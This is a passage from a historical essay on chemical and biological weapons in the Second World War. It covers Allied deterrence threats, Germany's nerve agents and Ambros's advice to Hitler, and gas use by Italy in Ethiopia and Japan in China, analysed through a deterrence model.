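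Roosevelt issued the warning on 5 June 1942. Time reported that he had gone through reports from General Joseph Stilwell and from an American military mission in Chungking, China's wartime capital, as well as transcripts of Chinese broadcasts. American officers had known about gas warfare in China for longer. The historian Wakabayashi describes a file, to which Stilwell contributed, on the reported use of mustard gas, chlorine and lewisite there from 1937 to the autumn of 1941, including large-scale operations.

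Roosevelt warned Japan to stop using gas, whereas Churchill had warned Germany not to start. In *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*, Roosevelt (1942) said that "if Japan persists in this inhuman form of warfare" against China or any other of the United Nations, the wartime alliance, America would treat it as an attack on itself and retaliate "in kind and in full measure". He did not say how soon Japan had to stop, or whether one more gas shell would count as persisting. He also did not promise that America would refrain from using gas if Japan complied, though a reader could infer it.

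The United States could not have carried out the threat at the time. The State Department had drafted the statement, apparently without clearing it with the War and Navy departments, and Burt and colleagues think the War Department would have objected that it could not retaliate "in full measure". This was close to what Stimson had feared in January. Even if Japan knew how little gas America had, it had reason to expect that American factories would soon make plenty.

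Japan kept using gas in China. In March 1943 Roosevelt said he was checking reports from Chungking of renewed attacks, according to *Poison gas (4-24-43)* (1943). He never retaliated. Reviewing Marion Girard Dorsey's *Holding Their Breath* in EuropeNow, the historian Richard Overy accepts her argument that the Allies needed solid proof that the enemy had approved the use of gas, and that they lacked it even for China. Bernstein similarly writes that Roosevelt and his advisers blamed local commanders for Japan's use of gas, and he thinks they were right.

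This explanation is not fully convincing. Roosevelt had called the reports "authoritative" when he issued the warning, and nothing in his wording exempted attacks that Tokyo had not ordered. It is reasonable to want better proof before retaliating with gas than before issuing a press statement. But if only an officially approved attack counts, an enemy can keep using gas on a small scale and let its local commanders take the blame. Bernstein also observes that a president looking for a pretext could have found one in these reports, and that Roosevelt's caution and his moral dislike of gas both inclined him against retaliating. Legro argues that a service whose culture is hostile to a weapon plays down enemy incidents and suppresses information that might lead to escalation, so he would expect the armed services to add to this reluctance. His evidence comes from Britain and Germany, though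 most American army leaders disliked gas too.

Roosevelt's inaction is what one would expect from the incentives of extended deterrence, since Chinese soldiers suffered the attacks but American soldiers would have shared the consequences of a wider gas war. The warning may have reduced the scale of Japanese gas attacks, since Bernstein describes the later incidents as scattered, but reports from the Chinese front were too patchy to establish a decline.

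Japan treated the Americans and British differently from the Chinese. When the Allies had overwhelming air superiority, their intelligence officers concluded that Japanese commanders had orders not to start using gas on their own initiative. Commanders were even to hold back certain smoke bombs, in case Anglo-American troops mistook the smoke for gas. In February 1944 the Vatican's representative in Washington wrote to Hull about a Japanese assurance. The State Department's *Assurance by the Japanese Government that it would not use poison gas* (1944) lists it as conditional on American restraint. So Roosevelt did not carry out his threat on China's behalf, but this did not lead Japan to doubt that America would retaliate if its own troops were gassed. Carrying out the threat might have ended the restraint that protected those troops.

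### The pledge of June 1943

Roosevelt's statement of 8 June 1943 covered every Axis power and every member of the alliance. This time he was responding to preparations for gas warfare rather than the use of gas. In the text reproduced in *Gas Warfare*, he said that evidence of "significant preparations" by the Axis was arriving with increasing frequency from a variety of sources. He warned that any use of gas would immediately bring the fullest possible retaliation on munition centres, seaports and other military objectives throughout the attacker's territory. The list of targets closely follows the one in the British statement of April.

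He also gave the assurance that had been missing in 1942, saying that the United States would "under no circumstances" use such weapons unless its enemies used them first. Hull got his declaration some seventeen months after proposing it, and Stimson got the threat of retaliation he had considered the only real deterrent. The pledge mattered more for the United States than it had for Britain, because the United States was outside the Geneva Protocol and no earlier American promise on gas had bound the government during the war. In 1945 the pledge became an obstacle for the officers who wanted to use gas against Japan.

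The Allies were also better equipped to carry out their threats. The American Chemical Warfare Service now had money and more than 60,000 employees, and Overy mentions British plans of 1943–1944 to smother German cities with gas at the first sign that Germany was using it. The British air staff drew up a list of targets and expanded the stock of gas bombs. Such preparations make a threat believable, but Overy notes that an enemy who discovered them might assume a gas attack was coming and attack first.

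The Evening Post's *German Repudiation* (1943) reported that German radio responded by denying that the Axis was thinking of using gas and saying that the "Anglo-Saxons" always wanted an alibi for using forbidden weapons. This was propaganda and may not have reflected what German leaders believed. But a government planning to use gas might first accuse its enemy of preparing to do so. Roosevelt's explicit pledge was the best available answer to the suspicion that his warning was such a pretext, although the Germans had only his word for it.

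### Petitions to protect Europe's Jews

Germany was murdering Jews with gas on an enormous scale, and some campaigners asked the Allies to extend their threat of retaliation to these killings. *Pressing at the Limits*, from the Museum of Tolerance, reports that the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation, founded in Washington in 1944, used some of the earlier warnings to justify its proposal. Bernstein reports that petitioners urged Roosevelt to threaten Germany with gas warfare unless it stopped the killing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff received the pleas, decided that the matter was not within "their cognizance" and took no action. Bernstein calls the petitioners relatively powerless and their failure predictable.

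The Committee's reading of the warnings had some basis. Roosevelt had promised in 1943 to treat gas attacks on any of the United Nations as attacks on America, and many of the victims were citizens of Poland, a member of the alliance. But he and Churchill had meant gas used as a weapon of war. In his broadcast of May 1942, Churchill had mentioned German mass executions but had not threatened to retaliate for them with gas.

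A threat on the Jews' behalf would also have been harder to make work. Like the warning to Japan, it would have demanded that the enemy stop something already under way, and the Allies would have had to set a deadline and be ready to act when it passed. Germany had kept gas out of its war with the Western Allies, so it could have called an Allied gas raid first use and retaliated against British cities or Allied troops. It is also unclear whether Hitler would have stopped the murders to avoid such a raid. The Joint Chiefs treated the proposal as outside their responsibility rather than rejecting it on any of these grounds, and so avoided weighing these difficulties against the lives that a threat might have saved.

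## German nerve agents and the mistaken belief that the Allies had them

When Churchill and Roosevelt threatened Germany with gas, they had mainly mustard gas and phosgene, both familiar from the First World War. Germany was by then making nerve agents, which disable the nervous system and are far more lethal. The Allies had nothing comparable and did not know that Germany did. Hitler could therefore have used nerve agents in 1943 or 1944 without risking a nerve-agent attack in return. But deterrence depends on what a government believes about its enemy, and a senior German chemist told Hitler that the Allies probably knew how to make nerve agents too.

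### What Germany had

In December 1936 Gerhard Schrader made the compound later called tabun while looking for new pesticides at the I.G. Farben chemical company. Kirby's *Nerve Gas* says that a single drop on a laboratory bench gave off enough vapour to sicken Schrader and a co-worker. A 1935 Reich ordinance required the company to report the discovery to the War Office, according to the medical review *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*, and the army then gave Schrader a laboratory to continue the work. His team produced sarin in 1938. According to the International Churchill Society (2022), the name combines letters from the names of four developers, including Otto Ambros, the chemist who later advised Hitler.

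Germany had only a pilot plant for nerve agents in 1939, and its first full-scale plant, at Dyhernfurth in Silesia, was working by 1942. According to the Science History Institute's *Know Your World War I Chemical Weapons*, the Nazis forced concentration camp prisoners to make tabun there and often denied them treatment after lethal exposure. *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro, 2000) notes that many of the newest agents did not exist in deliverable form when the war began. Beliefs about Allied nerve agents therefore cannot explain why Germany refrained from using gas in Poland or France, since it had hardly any nerve agent of its own.

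By the end of the war Germany had made at least 12,000 tons of tabun, but only about 60 tons of sarin and 3 of soman, a third nerve agent, according to *Simple Chemical and Cholinesterase Methods for the Detection of Nerve Agents*. If Bernstein's total of 70,000 tons for all German gases is comparable, tabun made up about a sixth. Hitler never had enough sarin for a campaign, although popular writers often ask why he did not use it.

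Estimates of how much tabun Germany had loaded into weapons vary. A press report reprinted in the Otago Daily Times' *Deadly War Gas* (1945) gave 10,000 tons of filled bombs and shells, while HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?* gives 7,000. Kirby writes that American forces captured 23,000 tons of tabun in aerial bombs and 6,000 tons in artillery shells. Together, these are more than twice what Germany is thought to have made, so his figures probably include the weight of the weapons.

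Experts have also disagreed about what these weapons could have done. Hot Air's *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin gas remains unsolved* (2017), which reposts a press report, quotes a US Army medical textbook's judgement that German nerve agent attacks would have been devastating and might have changed the outcome of the war. According to Kirby, the testers in the first American trials after the war decided that tabun was useful for harassment but unsuitable for retaliation. But they had tested it in American weapons designed for other gases, and by 1953 the US Air Force wanted tabun weapons for Korea.

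### Ambros's advice to Hitler

On 15 May 1943, about three weeks after Britain repeated its threat to gas German targets, Ambros attended a conference at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. He ran the armaments organisation's committee on chemical warfare agents. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and representatives of the General Staff also attended. Gas was the last item on the agenda and took about an hour. Ambros later described the discussion at the trial of I.G. Farben's managers, in testimony reproduced in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII*.

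Ambros showed Hitler a table of what the General Staff wanted, what the factories were making and what was in stock. For most gases, production was less than half of what the General Staff wanted. Hitler was disappointed and asked what the other side was doing. Ambros replied that countries with plenty of ethylene, a raw material for mustard gas, could perhaps make more of the gas than Germany. Hitler accepted this but said that Germany had a monopoly on tabun.

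Ambros answered that he had "justified reasons to assume that Tabun, too, is known abroad". He said that tabun had appeared in print as early as 1902 and that the new agents were in patents. If Germany used them, he said, other countries would very soon be able to copy them and produce them in much larger quantities.

His claim about the literature was almost certainly wrong. HistoryNet reports that Frank Dinan, a chemistry professor at Canisius College in New York, searched publications from 1896 to 1912 and found no reference to tabun. The authorities had issued I.G. Farben's patent in secret, so foreign chemists could not learn the compound's composition from it. Even a genuine article from 1902 would have been weak evidence that the Allies had nerve agents, because a chemist can describe a compound without noticing that it would make a weapon. Schrader himself discovered tabun's effects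 only by accident.

Allied silence also misled the Germans. Kirby writes that the Germans took British censorship of pesticide research as a sign that the Allies knew about nerve agents. AirVectors' *A History Of Chemical Warfare* attributes the silence to American secrecy about DDT, an insecticide that was valuable to armies in malarial regions. (It wrongly places DDT in the same chemical family as tabun.) Either way, the guess was reasonable, because German chemists could see that the Allies were hiding something about pesticides, and their own nerve agents had come from pesticide research. But in his account of the meeting, Ambros described giving Hitler only the article and the patents as evidence.

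Dinan thinks Ambros lied to Hitler on purpose. As a member of I.G. Farben's board, Ambros must have known that the patent was secret, and Dinan suspects that Speer brought him to the conference to help talk Hitler out of using tabun. This is possible, but Ambros's conduct at his trial counts against it. He insisted that he had given objective technical advice, even though claiming to have deceived Hitler to prevent a gas war would have been one of his best defences. He may instead have misremembered an article about a related compound. Dinan's search suggests that the statement was false, but it cannot show that Ambros knew this.

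### What the Allies knew

The Allies had heard rumours of nerve gas well before the conference. On 18 June 1942 the U.S. War Department's intelligence bulletin *Nerve Gas* (1942) mentioned unconfirmed reports that Germany had used such a gas in Russia. The Chemical Warfare Service commented that American chemists knew of no practicable agent with those properties, but that it was still investigating because the rumours persisted. In March 1943 the War Department said that the gases Germany might use did "not differ materially" from those of other powers.

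According to Kirby, better evidence came later that year, when British interrogators questioned a German chemist who had worked with sarin. But the Allies did not grasp the significance of the German work until they began to capture chemical dumps in April 1945. Intelligence officers expected improvements on the gases they already knew, so scattered reports of something different did not alarm them much. Another wartime bulletin, the U.S. War Department's *New Type of German Vesicant Reported*, for example, described growing evidence that Germany was making a new blister gas, apparently in Poland.

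In Britain, Bernard Saunders and his colleagues had studied DFP, a relative of tabun that attacks the nervous system in a similar way but is much less deadly. American researchers looked at related compounds and, Kirby writes, concluded that they were useful only for irritating the eyes. Ambros was therefore right that chemists abroad were working in the same field, but he wrongly inferred that they had found what Schrader had.

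His prediction that the Allies would soon copy German nerve agents was more plausible, since the Allies had large chemical industries and could have examined unexploded German shells. But the United States did not begin full production of sarin until 1953, eight years after it captured German weapons. The work had low priority until the Korean War, and a wartime programme would surely have moved faster. Even so, the manufacturing problems Kirby describes suggest that a German monopoly in 1943 might have lasted for much of the rest of the war.

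### How far to trust the witnesses

Captured weapons confirm that Germany had large stocks of tabun, and the American bulletins show that the US War Department did not understand what it faced. The evidence for what Hitler heard and believed is much weaker. It comes mainly from Ambros and Speer, who both faced war crimes charges and had reason to present themselves as having helped prevent a gas war. HistoryNet cites Speer's memoirs for the conference, but the exchange about tabun it prints matches Ambros's testimony almost word for word, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

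Ambros was answering his own lawyer, who at one point asked him to confirm that his view had been objective. He also played down his role, calling his committee one of hundreds. The tribunal later convicted him over the company's use of slave labour.

Speer and Ambros both blamed three Nazi leaders, Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann, for wanting to use gas. Ley and Goebbels were dead by the time Speer testified in June 1946, and Bormann was missing, so none could reply. Ambros gave his evidence after Speer and admitted he had never spoken to any of the three. He may have been repeating what he had heard from Speer or read in the newspapers.

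There are also reasons to believe parts of the testimony. Ambros did not claim to have changed Hitler's mind. When asked, he said that Hitler had not wanted to use gas, although some of the people around Hitler had. If so, his advice strengthened Hitler's existing reluctance. Ambros also said that the conference discussed an army plan to expand tabun production, which the army withdrew a few months later. This fits poorly with the story that his warning immediately decided the question. Hitler could have wanted more tabun even if he believed the Allies had it, because he would have needed it to retaliate.

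Speer gave a different reason for German restraint in his Nuremberg testimony, recorded in Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for IMT*. He said that no military man favoured gas, because Allied air superiority would have brought catastrophe on Germany's "unprotected" cities. He did not mention fear of Allied nerve agents in this explanation. The court could check part of his account, since he cited a surviving letter of October 1944 asking Hitler for permission to stop gas production. But he admitted that he was no expert on gas, and his claim that no respirator could protect soldiers from the new agents made his own efforts to stop them look more important.

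### Would mustard gas have been enough?

The generals' fear, as Speer described it, did not depend on the Allies having nerve agents. Kirby writes that American air units in Europe could have begun retaliating within 24 hours, and Allied plans relied on bombs filled with mustard gas and phosgene. *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* concludes that Germany had the better agents but the Allies would have had the advantage in total quantity. Tabun might have killed more people per ton, but the Luftwaffe could deliver far fewer tons than the Allied air forces.

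Germany's army was also vulnerable to the older gases. Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn’t Happen* reports that Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, said after his capture that Germany had not used gas because its army depended on horses. A fuller version quoted on a military history blog (coolbert, 2016) adds that the army had never designed a gas mask that let a horse breathe well enough to pull a cart. Göring's explanation accounts for only part of Germany's restraint. Germany had used gas in the First World War with an army that also relied on horses, and the need for horses would not have prevented a gas raid on London. But it made retaliation more damaging, and mustard gas would have been enough to disable the animals.

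Germany's preference for fast movement was a reason to avoid gas mostly in the early campaigns, when the army was winning without it. *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* notes that contaminated ground would have slowed Germany's own troops. This objection was weaker after 1943, when Germany was mostly on the defensive and might have welcomed ground that the enemy could not easily cross. It also applies poorly to sarin, which does not linger as mustard gas does. The same account finds little evidence for the popular idea that Hitler held back because he had been gassed in the First World War.

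Shortages of raw materials limited how long Germany could have fought a gas war. Legro argues that these shortages, along with early victories by other means, led Germany to give gas less priority even apart from its fear of retaliation. But Germany could still have attacked with gas. When Speer told Hitler in October 1944 that industry needed the ingredients for other purposes, Hitler ordered production to continue. A government short of gas might also save what it had for a single decisive battle, such as the Normandy landings.

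The threat of Allied mustard gas alone would probably have deterred the German armed forces. They had refrained from using gas for years before they had much tabun, and the reasons Speer gave for their opposition would have applied whatever the Allies knew about nerve agents. It is less clear that this threat would have deterred Hitler. According to Ambros, Hitler accepted that the Allies could make more mustard gas but still brought up tabun as Germany's advantage. In the game described earlier, a German monopoly on nerve agents could raise P, the value to Germany of a war in which both sides used gas, perhaps even above R, the value of continued restraint. A mistaken belief that the Allies also had nerve agents would have removed this incentive to use gas.

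### Deterrence by accident

The Allies gained this protection unintentionally. They had withheld information about pesticides for other reasons, and the Germans could not tell whether the Allies had no nerve agents or were hiding them. The Geneva Protocol provided for no inspections that could have settled the question. Germany therefore relied on what it knew from its own research and assumed that the Allies had nerve agents too. A less advanced country might not have suspected this, because it would not have known that such weapons were possible.

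Accidental deterrence of this kind is unreliable. A well-placed spy could have told Hitler that the Allies had no nerve agents, and the Allies could not have noticed the loss because they did not know his mistake was protecting them. The mistake could also have led Hitler to use nerve agents first if he had thought the Allies were about to use them.

Germany's secrecy also meant that tabun could not deter the Allies from using gas first, because they did not know it existed. If Churchill had carried out the gas attacks he considered in 1944, he would have expected Germany to reply with mustard gas.

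## Gas and germ weapons against opponents who could not reply in kind

If fear of retaliation kept gas out of the war between Germany and the Western Allies, governments should have been more willing to use it against enemies who had none. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China from 1937. In the game described earlier, an attacker in this position gets T every month and never gets P. But the Ethiopians and Chinese also had hardly any gas masks, and their attackers considered them inferior. Their inability to retaliate is therefore only one possible reason for the attacks.

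### Italy in Ethiopia

Italy ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1928 without reservations, although an Italian plan for invading Ethiopia had included gas since 1926. Carnevale (2023), in *Proteste inascoltate*, dates the decision for war to 30 December 1934, when Benito Mussolini called for absolute superiority in artillery and gas. The main weapon was the C.500.T, a bomb that carried 212 kg of mustard gas and burst 250 metres above the ground. In May 1935 the Italian chiefs of staff agreed to use aircraft as a weapon of terror.

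Ethiopia had no gas and almost no air force. It ordered 3,000 gas masks from Japan that never arrived, while Italy stocked 100,000 for its own side. In May 1935 Italy complained to France that six foreign ships had brought gas to the Ethiopians. The story was false, but Italian pressure still stopped French arms from reaching Ethiopia.

The invasion began on 3 October 1935, and for the first eleven weeks the Italians seem to have fought without gas. Newspapers reported gas attacks anyway. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, had suggested spreading such stories, true or not, as soon as war broke out, in the hope of discouraging real attacks.

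In December 1935 an Ethiopian counter-offensive surprised the Italians, and Marshal Pietro Badoglio ordered gas attacks along the Takkaze river on 22–23 December, before Mussolini's authorisation reached him on 28 December. General Rodolfo Graziani, who commanded in the south and had asked for permission in September, began using gas on 24 December. *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* (Grip and Hart, 2009) reports that Italian aircraft first dropped mustard gas bombs and later sprayed liquid mustard from onboard tanks. Most Ethiopian soldiers wore light clothing and went barefoot or in sandals, so masks alone would not have protected them from mustard gas, which burns the skin.

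The heaviest attack came in February 1936 at Amba Aradam, a mountain stronghold, where aircraft dropped more than 100 tonnes of mustard gas in five days. A secret Italian air staff report of 1953 listed 1,020 C.500.T bombs on the northern front, which would have held about 216 tonnes. Carnevale gives at least 350 tonnes as the total for all gases in the war.

Historians disagree about how much the gas achieved. Grip and Hart think it helped turn the fighting in Italy's favour, partly by protecting the flanks of its advancing columns, whereas Carnevale considers it a terror weapon that did not decide the war. A Soviet estimate attributes 15,000 of 50,000 Ethiopian casualties to gas, but Grip and Hart doubt that anyone will ever establish accurate numbers. The biologist Matthew Meselson (1990), in *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection*, estimates that about five tons of mustard gas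 can cause heavy casualties among unprotected people across a square kilometre of open ground. At that rate, 350 tonnes would have covered about 70 square kilometres, a tiny part of the theatre of war, though the effect could have been much greater at river crossings and on crowded roads.

Italy went on using gas after it annexed Ethiopia. Mussolini authorised its use against the resistance in June 1936. In the spring of 1939, according to The New York Review of Books, Italian forces used mustard gas on resistance fighters, their families and villagers sheltering in a cave. Well over a thousand people probably died, either from the gas or in executions after they surrendered.

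Mussolini also authorised germ weapons, but Badoglio opposed them because he could not predict the consequences, and Italy did not use them. Ethiopia could not have retaliated with germs, so fear of reprisal does not explain Italy's restraint. In the model's terms, T was lower than R for a weapon that might infect the attacker's own troops.

### The League of Nations' response

Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia protested to the League on 30 December 1935, and his government repeatedly asked for an impartial inquiry. Foreign doctors with Red Cross units described the burns they had treated. Some other reports were less independent. Engert (1936), in *The Chargé in Ethiopia (Engert) to the Secretary of State*, sent Washington a communiqué about mustard bombs near Makale on 21 January. The same attack appears in a list that Ethiopia gave the League in April, but both reports probably came from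 the Ethiopian government. Britain, however, gave the League its own evidence that month in a confidential document.

The League's Council had left any investigation to the International Red Cross, which refused to help, citing its neutrality. When a League committee took up the matter in April, France insisted that any inquiry cover violations by both sides. The committee finally asked both sides to obey the laws of war. Carnevale attributes this to Britain and France hoping to keep Mussolini as a partner against Germany. Anthony Eden, the British Foreign Secretary, worried that dictatorships might use gas in a future European war, but neither Britain nor France threatened to use gas on Ethiopia's behalf. Churchill later made such a threat on behalf of the Soviet Union.

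Italy defended itself by accusing Ethiopian soldiers of mutilating prisoners and firing expanding bullets, which the law of war prohibited. On 20 April its delegate, Pompeo Aloisi, invoked reprisal in the legal sense, telling the Council that no convention forbade using gas in response to atrocities. Ethiopian soldiers did commit atrocities, but Mussolini had called for gas superiority nine months before the invasion, so Italy's use of gas can hardly have been a response to them.

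Foreign criticism, which carried no threat of punishment, restrained Italy only briefly. In early January 1936 Mussolini told Badoglio to avoid further gas attacks, and Fulvio Suvich, the under-secretary at the Italian Foreign Ministry, advised him that they would have political repercussions. But Graziani's forces used 1.7 tonnes of gas in a battle that began on 12 January, and the bombing of Amba Aradam followed within a month.

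### Japan in China

Japan had signed the Geneva Protocol but not ratified it. It made its gas mainly on the island of Ōkunoshima, near Hiroshima, and, according to Doglia (2018), used the output almost exclusively against China. The army began with irritants. During the Suchow campaign in May 1938, it used tear gas and an arsenic compound that caused sneezing and vomiting, and it used both again at Hankow later that year.

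These details come from the *Intelligence Report on Japanese Chemical Warfare* (1946) by the Office of the Chief Chemical Officer, GHQ, AFPAC, the headquarters of US Army forces in the Pacific. Japanese commanders insisted to American interrogators that the irritants were not legally poison gases because they did not kill or cause lasting harm. But the Americans had captured a secret Japanese army document that described Chinese soldiers dying of asphyxiation after an attack with these agents.

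All the officers denied using mustard gas or lewisite, another blister agent, but Japanese documents contradict them. The Japan Times' *Detailed report documents Japan's use of nerve agents in Second Sino-Japanese War* (2019) describes a unit's own report on fighting in Shanxi province in July 1939, which includes copies of orders to use gas shells. The unit planned to fire "yellow" shells, which held a blister agent, and "red" shells, which held the sneezing agent. Neither was a nerve agent, despite the headline. Wakabayashi notes that Japanese army papers analysed in the 1980s support Chinese reports of gas attacks at Anking and Ichang.

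Field Marshal Shunroku Hata told the Americans that Imperial General Headquarters in Tokyo had approved his request to use tear and sneezing gas. The American investigators concluded that the chief of the Army General Staff authorised gas in China, probably without asking the Emperor, but their witnesses had an obvious motive to protect the Emperor. According to the Far Outliers blog post *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005), Emperor Hirohito approved a request in July 1940 to let the commander in southern China use gas. Roosevelt's advisers blamed local commanders for Japanese gas attacks, but Hata's account shows that they were wrong, at least about the irritants.

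The best-known estimates of the scale of Japanese gas use come from Chinese sources. A 1946 Nationalist government count recorded 1,312 uses of gas and 36,968 casualties. Wakabayashi, in *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*, considers these figures too low, partly because they largely left out attacks on Communist guerrillas. He summarises a 1991 study by Chi Hsüeh-jen of the Chinese army, which gives the approximate casualty figures below.

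| Chinese forces attacked | Uses of gas | Casualties | Casualties per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular troops, mostly Nationalist | 1,668 | 47,000 | 28 |
| Communist guerrillas, including civilians | 423 | 33,000 | 78 |
| Total | 2,091 | 80,000 | 38 |

Chi's study had a political purpose, since China wanted Japan to take responsibility for removing some two million gas shells and canisters it had abandoned in China. Kentarō Awaya, a leading Japanese authority, nevertheless called the study highly reliable because it agrees with Japanese army records on many points. The difference between the two groups of victims may exist because guerrillas and villagers had less protection than regular troops, but it may also reflect the different kinds of sources Chi used to supplement the older count.

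He could identify the type of gas in 671 attacks, of which 125, fewer than one in five, used mustard or another lethal gas. The irritants could still contribute to deaths. Awaya argues that Japanese soldiers often used gas to disable Chinese troops and then killed them with bayonets, swords or bullets, which left little sign that gas had played any part.

### Plague and Unit 731

Japan also attacked China with disease. The army's Unit 731, under General Shirō Ishii at Pingfang in Manchuria, developed germ weapons and experimented on prisoners. Far Outliers dates the first experimental use of these weapons in China to 1940 and says that Hirohito sanctioned it, though no surviving document links him directly to germ warfare. China accused Japan of dropping plague on its cities from aircraft and reported hundreds of deaths, but in 1942 British and American experts did not believe the reports.

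Ishii had planned the attacks to look like natural outbreaks. In 1946 David Sutton, an American lawyer preparing the war crimes trials in Tokyo, interviewed doctors who had reported the plague, but none of them had seen the aircraft. He concluded that the evidence was too weak for a prosecution. A country that cannot tell an attack from an epidemic is unlikely to retaliate, whatever weapons it has. The plague attacks are therefore weaker evidence for the deterrence explanation than the gas attacks, because Japan was protected by the disguise as well as by China's inability to reply.

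After the war, American investigators also looked for a connection between germ warfare and the balloons Japan had sent to bomb the United States. They found no evidence of one but could not rule it out.

### Trapped defenders and prisoners

Germany's clearest reported use of gas in combat was against people trapped underground. After German troops overran the Kerch peninsula in Crimea in May 1942, thousands of Soviet soldiers and civilians held out in the quarries at Adzhimushkay. German forces blocked the exits and sent gas or toxic smoke into the tunnels. Accounts differ on which it was and on how many people it killed during a siege in which they also faced hunger, thirst and explosions. There are similar reports of smaller attacks on tunnels and catacombs at Sevastopol and Odessa.

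The case of the quarries only partly resembles those of Ethiopia and China. The people underground could not retaliate, but the Soviet Union had gas, and Churchill had threatened about two weeks earlier to use British gas on its behalf. If the Germans did use poison gas there, the threat failed to prevent it, and neither Britain nor the Soviet Union retaliated. German commanders may have thought the risk small because the defenders were cut off and the evidence was underground. They did not then use gas openly against the Red Army in the field, where it would have been much harder to deny.

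Germany used carbon monoxide and hydrogen cyanide in gas chambers to murder Jews and other captives. These victims had no army to retaliate for them, so reprisal in kind was never a constraint, and the killings were not a failure of deterrence in gas warfare. They do show that German leaders had no general moral objection to killing people with gas, which makes it hard to explain their restraint on the battlefield by moral scruples alone.

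Japan also poisoned captives. Chi documented 39 cases of gas experiments, in which about 3,000 prisoners died. The Associated Press's *Report Alleges Chemical Arms Atrocities by Japan in WWII* describes an article in which the researcher Yuki Tanaka charged that Japan had tested poison on prisoners of war, including Americans. If he was right, American nationality did not protect prisoners when their own army could not see how they were treated.

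### The same army against two enemies

Japan offers the best comparison in the war, because its army fought at the same time against an enemy without gas and against enemies who could retaliate. It treated them differently even before Pearl Harbor. According to Far Outliers, when Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the army's chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, prohibited the use of gas. Hirohito had approved its use in southern China a year earlier. Roosevelt's warning came almost a year after Sugiyama's order, so it cannot have created the distinction.

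When war with the Western powers began, the army ordered its commanders not to use gas on them. That restraint cost Japan little at first, since it was winning without gas. By 1944 it was losing, and the General Staff wanted to use gas, especially in the Marianas campaign. Hideki Tōjō, who was then both Prime Minister and War Minister, told American interrogators that he had forbidden it. He gave three reasons:

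- Japan had obligations under international law.
- Japanese factories could never match American production of gas.
- Japan's crowded cities were especially vulnerable to retaliation from the air.

The legal reason is hard to believe from a government that had allowed gas in China for years, though Tōjō may have shared his officers' view that irritants did not count. The other two reasons are what one would expect from a government deterred by retaliation. Tōjō was facing trial and had reason to look responsible, but the army's actions support his account. In the summer of 1944 it recalled gas munitions from troops in the field to depots in the rear. Its leaders feared that Germany would use gas in desperation and that the Allies would then retaliate against Japan as well. They also feared that an isolated Japanese unit might provoke the Allies. They were prepared to ignore small-scale Allied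 use, so their strategy was more forgiving than a grim trigger.

The precautions did not prevent all use of gas. Chicago Boyz, a blog, reproduces a US Army document of March 1945 that mentions isolated Japanese use of tear gas and vomiting gas on Luzon, in the Philippines. Japanese officers refused to call these agents poison gas, and the United States did not retaliate for their use.

It is less clear whether Japan reduced its use of gas in China after Roosevelt's warning of June 1942. Hata and Tōjō said that the policy of using irritants there remained in force until at least late 1944, and Chinese documents contain allegations of gas attacks as late as May 1945. But Meselson dates Japanese use to 1938–1942, which would fit a sharp decline after the warning. Wakabayashi's summary of the Chinese counts divides the attacks by type of opponent, not by year, so it doesn't show whether they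 declined.

The army cut back its offensive gas training in 1942 and disbanded or converted most of its offensive gas units. Officials at its chemical warfare school said that the Emperor feared troops would use gas without permission. The timing suggests concern about the new war with the West, but the decision may have had nothing to do with Roosevelt's statement. If gas attacks in China became rarer, the reason may be that the army was fighting fewer large offensives there. The evidence does show that Japan continued to use gas in China after the warning.

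### Masks, race, terrain and witnesses

Chinese soldiers had less protection against gas than American soldiers, as well as less ability to retaliate. They had to improvise masks by wrapping crushed charcoal or pebbles in cloth. Meselson argues that protection mattered a great deal, because every force attacked with gas after the First World War lacked masks at first. A well-fitted mask protects the eyes and lungs completely, and he thinks that explosives are generally more effective than gas against well-protected soldiers. Japan might therefore have refrained from gassing Americans because it would have wasted shells.

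The pattern of use fits both deterrence and the explanation that gas was useless against protected troops, since American troops had both masks and gas while the Chinese had neither. Tōjō's recorded reasons give some support to deterrence, because he spoke of American factories and Japanese cities and did not mention American masks. If he had thought only that gas would not work against protected troops, Japan would have had little reason to take gas shells away from its own units or to put up with minor Allied attacks.

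Racial contempt probably made it easier to order gas attacks in Ethiopia and China, but it does not explain the whole pattern. Even Engert, the American diplomat in Addis Ababa who had passed on reports of mustard bombs, believed Ethiopians had a natural resistance to gas. But Nazi leaders regarded Slavs as subhuman and let enormous numbers of Soviet prisoners starve, and Germany still did not make gas a regular weapon against the Red Army, which could have retaliated with its own.

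Terrain also affected where gas was useful. Gas can reach people in caves, tunnels and quarries who are sheltered from shells and bullets, which helps explain the attacks in Crimea and in the Ethiopian cave in 1939. But Japanese troops also defended caves on Pacific islands, and American officers who wanted to gas them did not get permission.

Distance from witnesses may have encouraged attacks in remote parts of China, but it does little to explain Ethiopia, where Italy kept using gas while foreign doctors, journalists and military observers were reporting it. Japan also continued its gas attacks after the League condemned them in May 1938. Witnesses' reports made little difference when nobody was prepared to act on them.

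Armies have not always used gas against opponents who could not retaliate. Meselson counts about 200 wars between 1918 and 1990, with gas used in only a few, though in many of them neither side had any. The Spanish Civil War of 1936–1939 is stronger evidence. Spain's army had dropped mustard gas on Moroccan rebels in the 1920s, and Italy sent forces to help Francisco Franco within months of its victory in Ethiopia. The Spanish Republic had little capacity for gas warfare, yet gas never became a regular weapon in the war. Franco may have worried that the Soviet Union would supply the Republic with gas, which would be a form of deterrence. He may also have been unwilling to do to Spaniards what his army had done to Moroccans, or have seen little use for gas in a country he expected to govern.

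## Temptation in a crisis: Britain in 1940 and 1944, Germany in 1945

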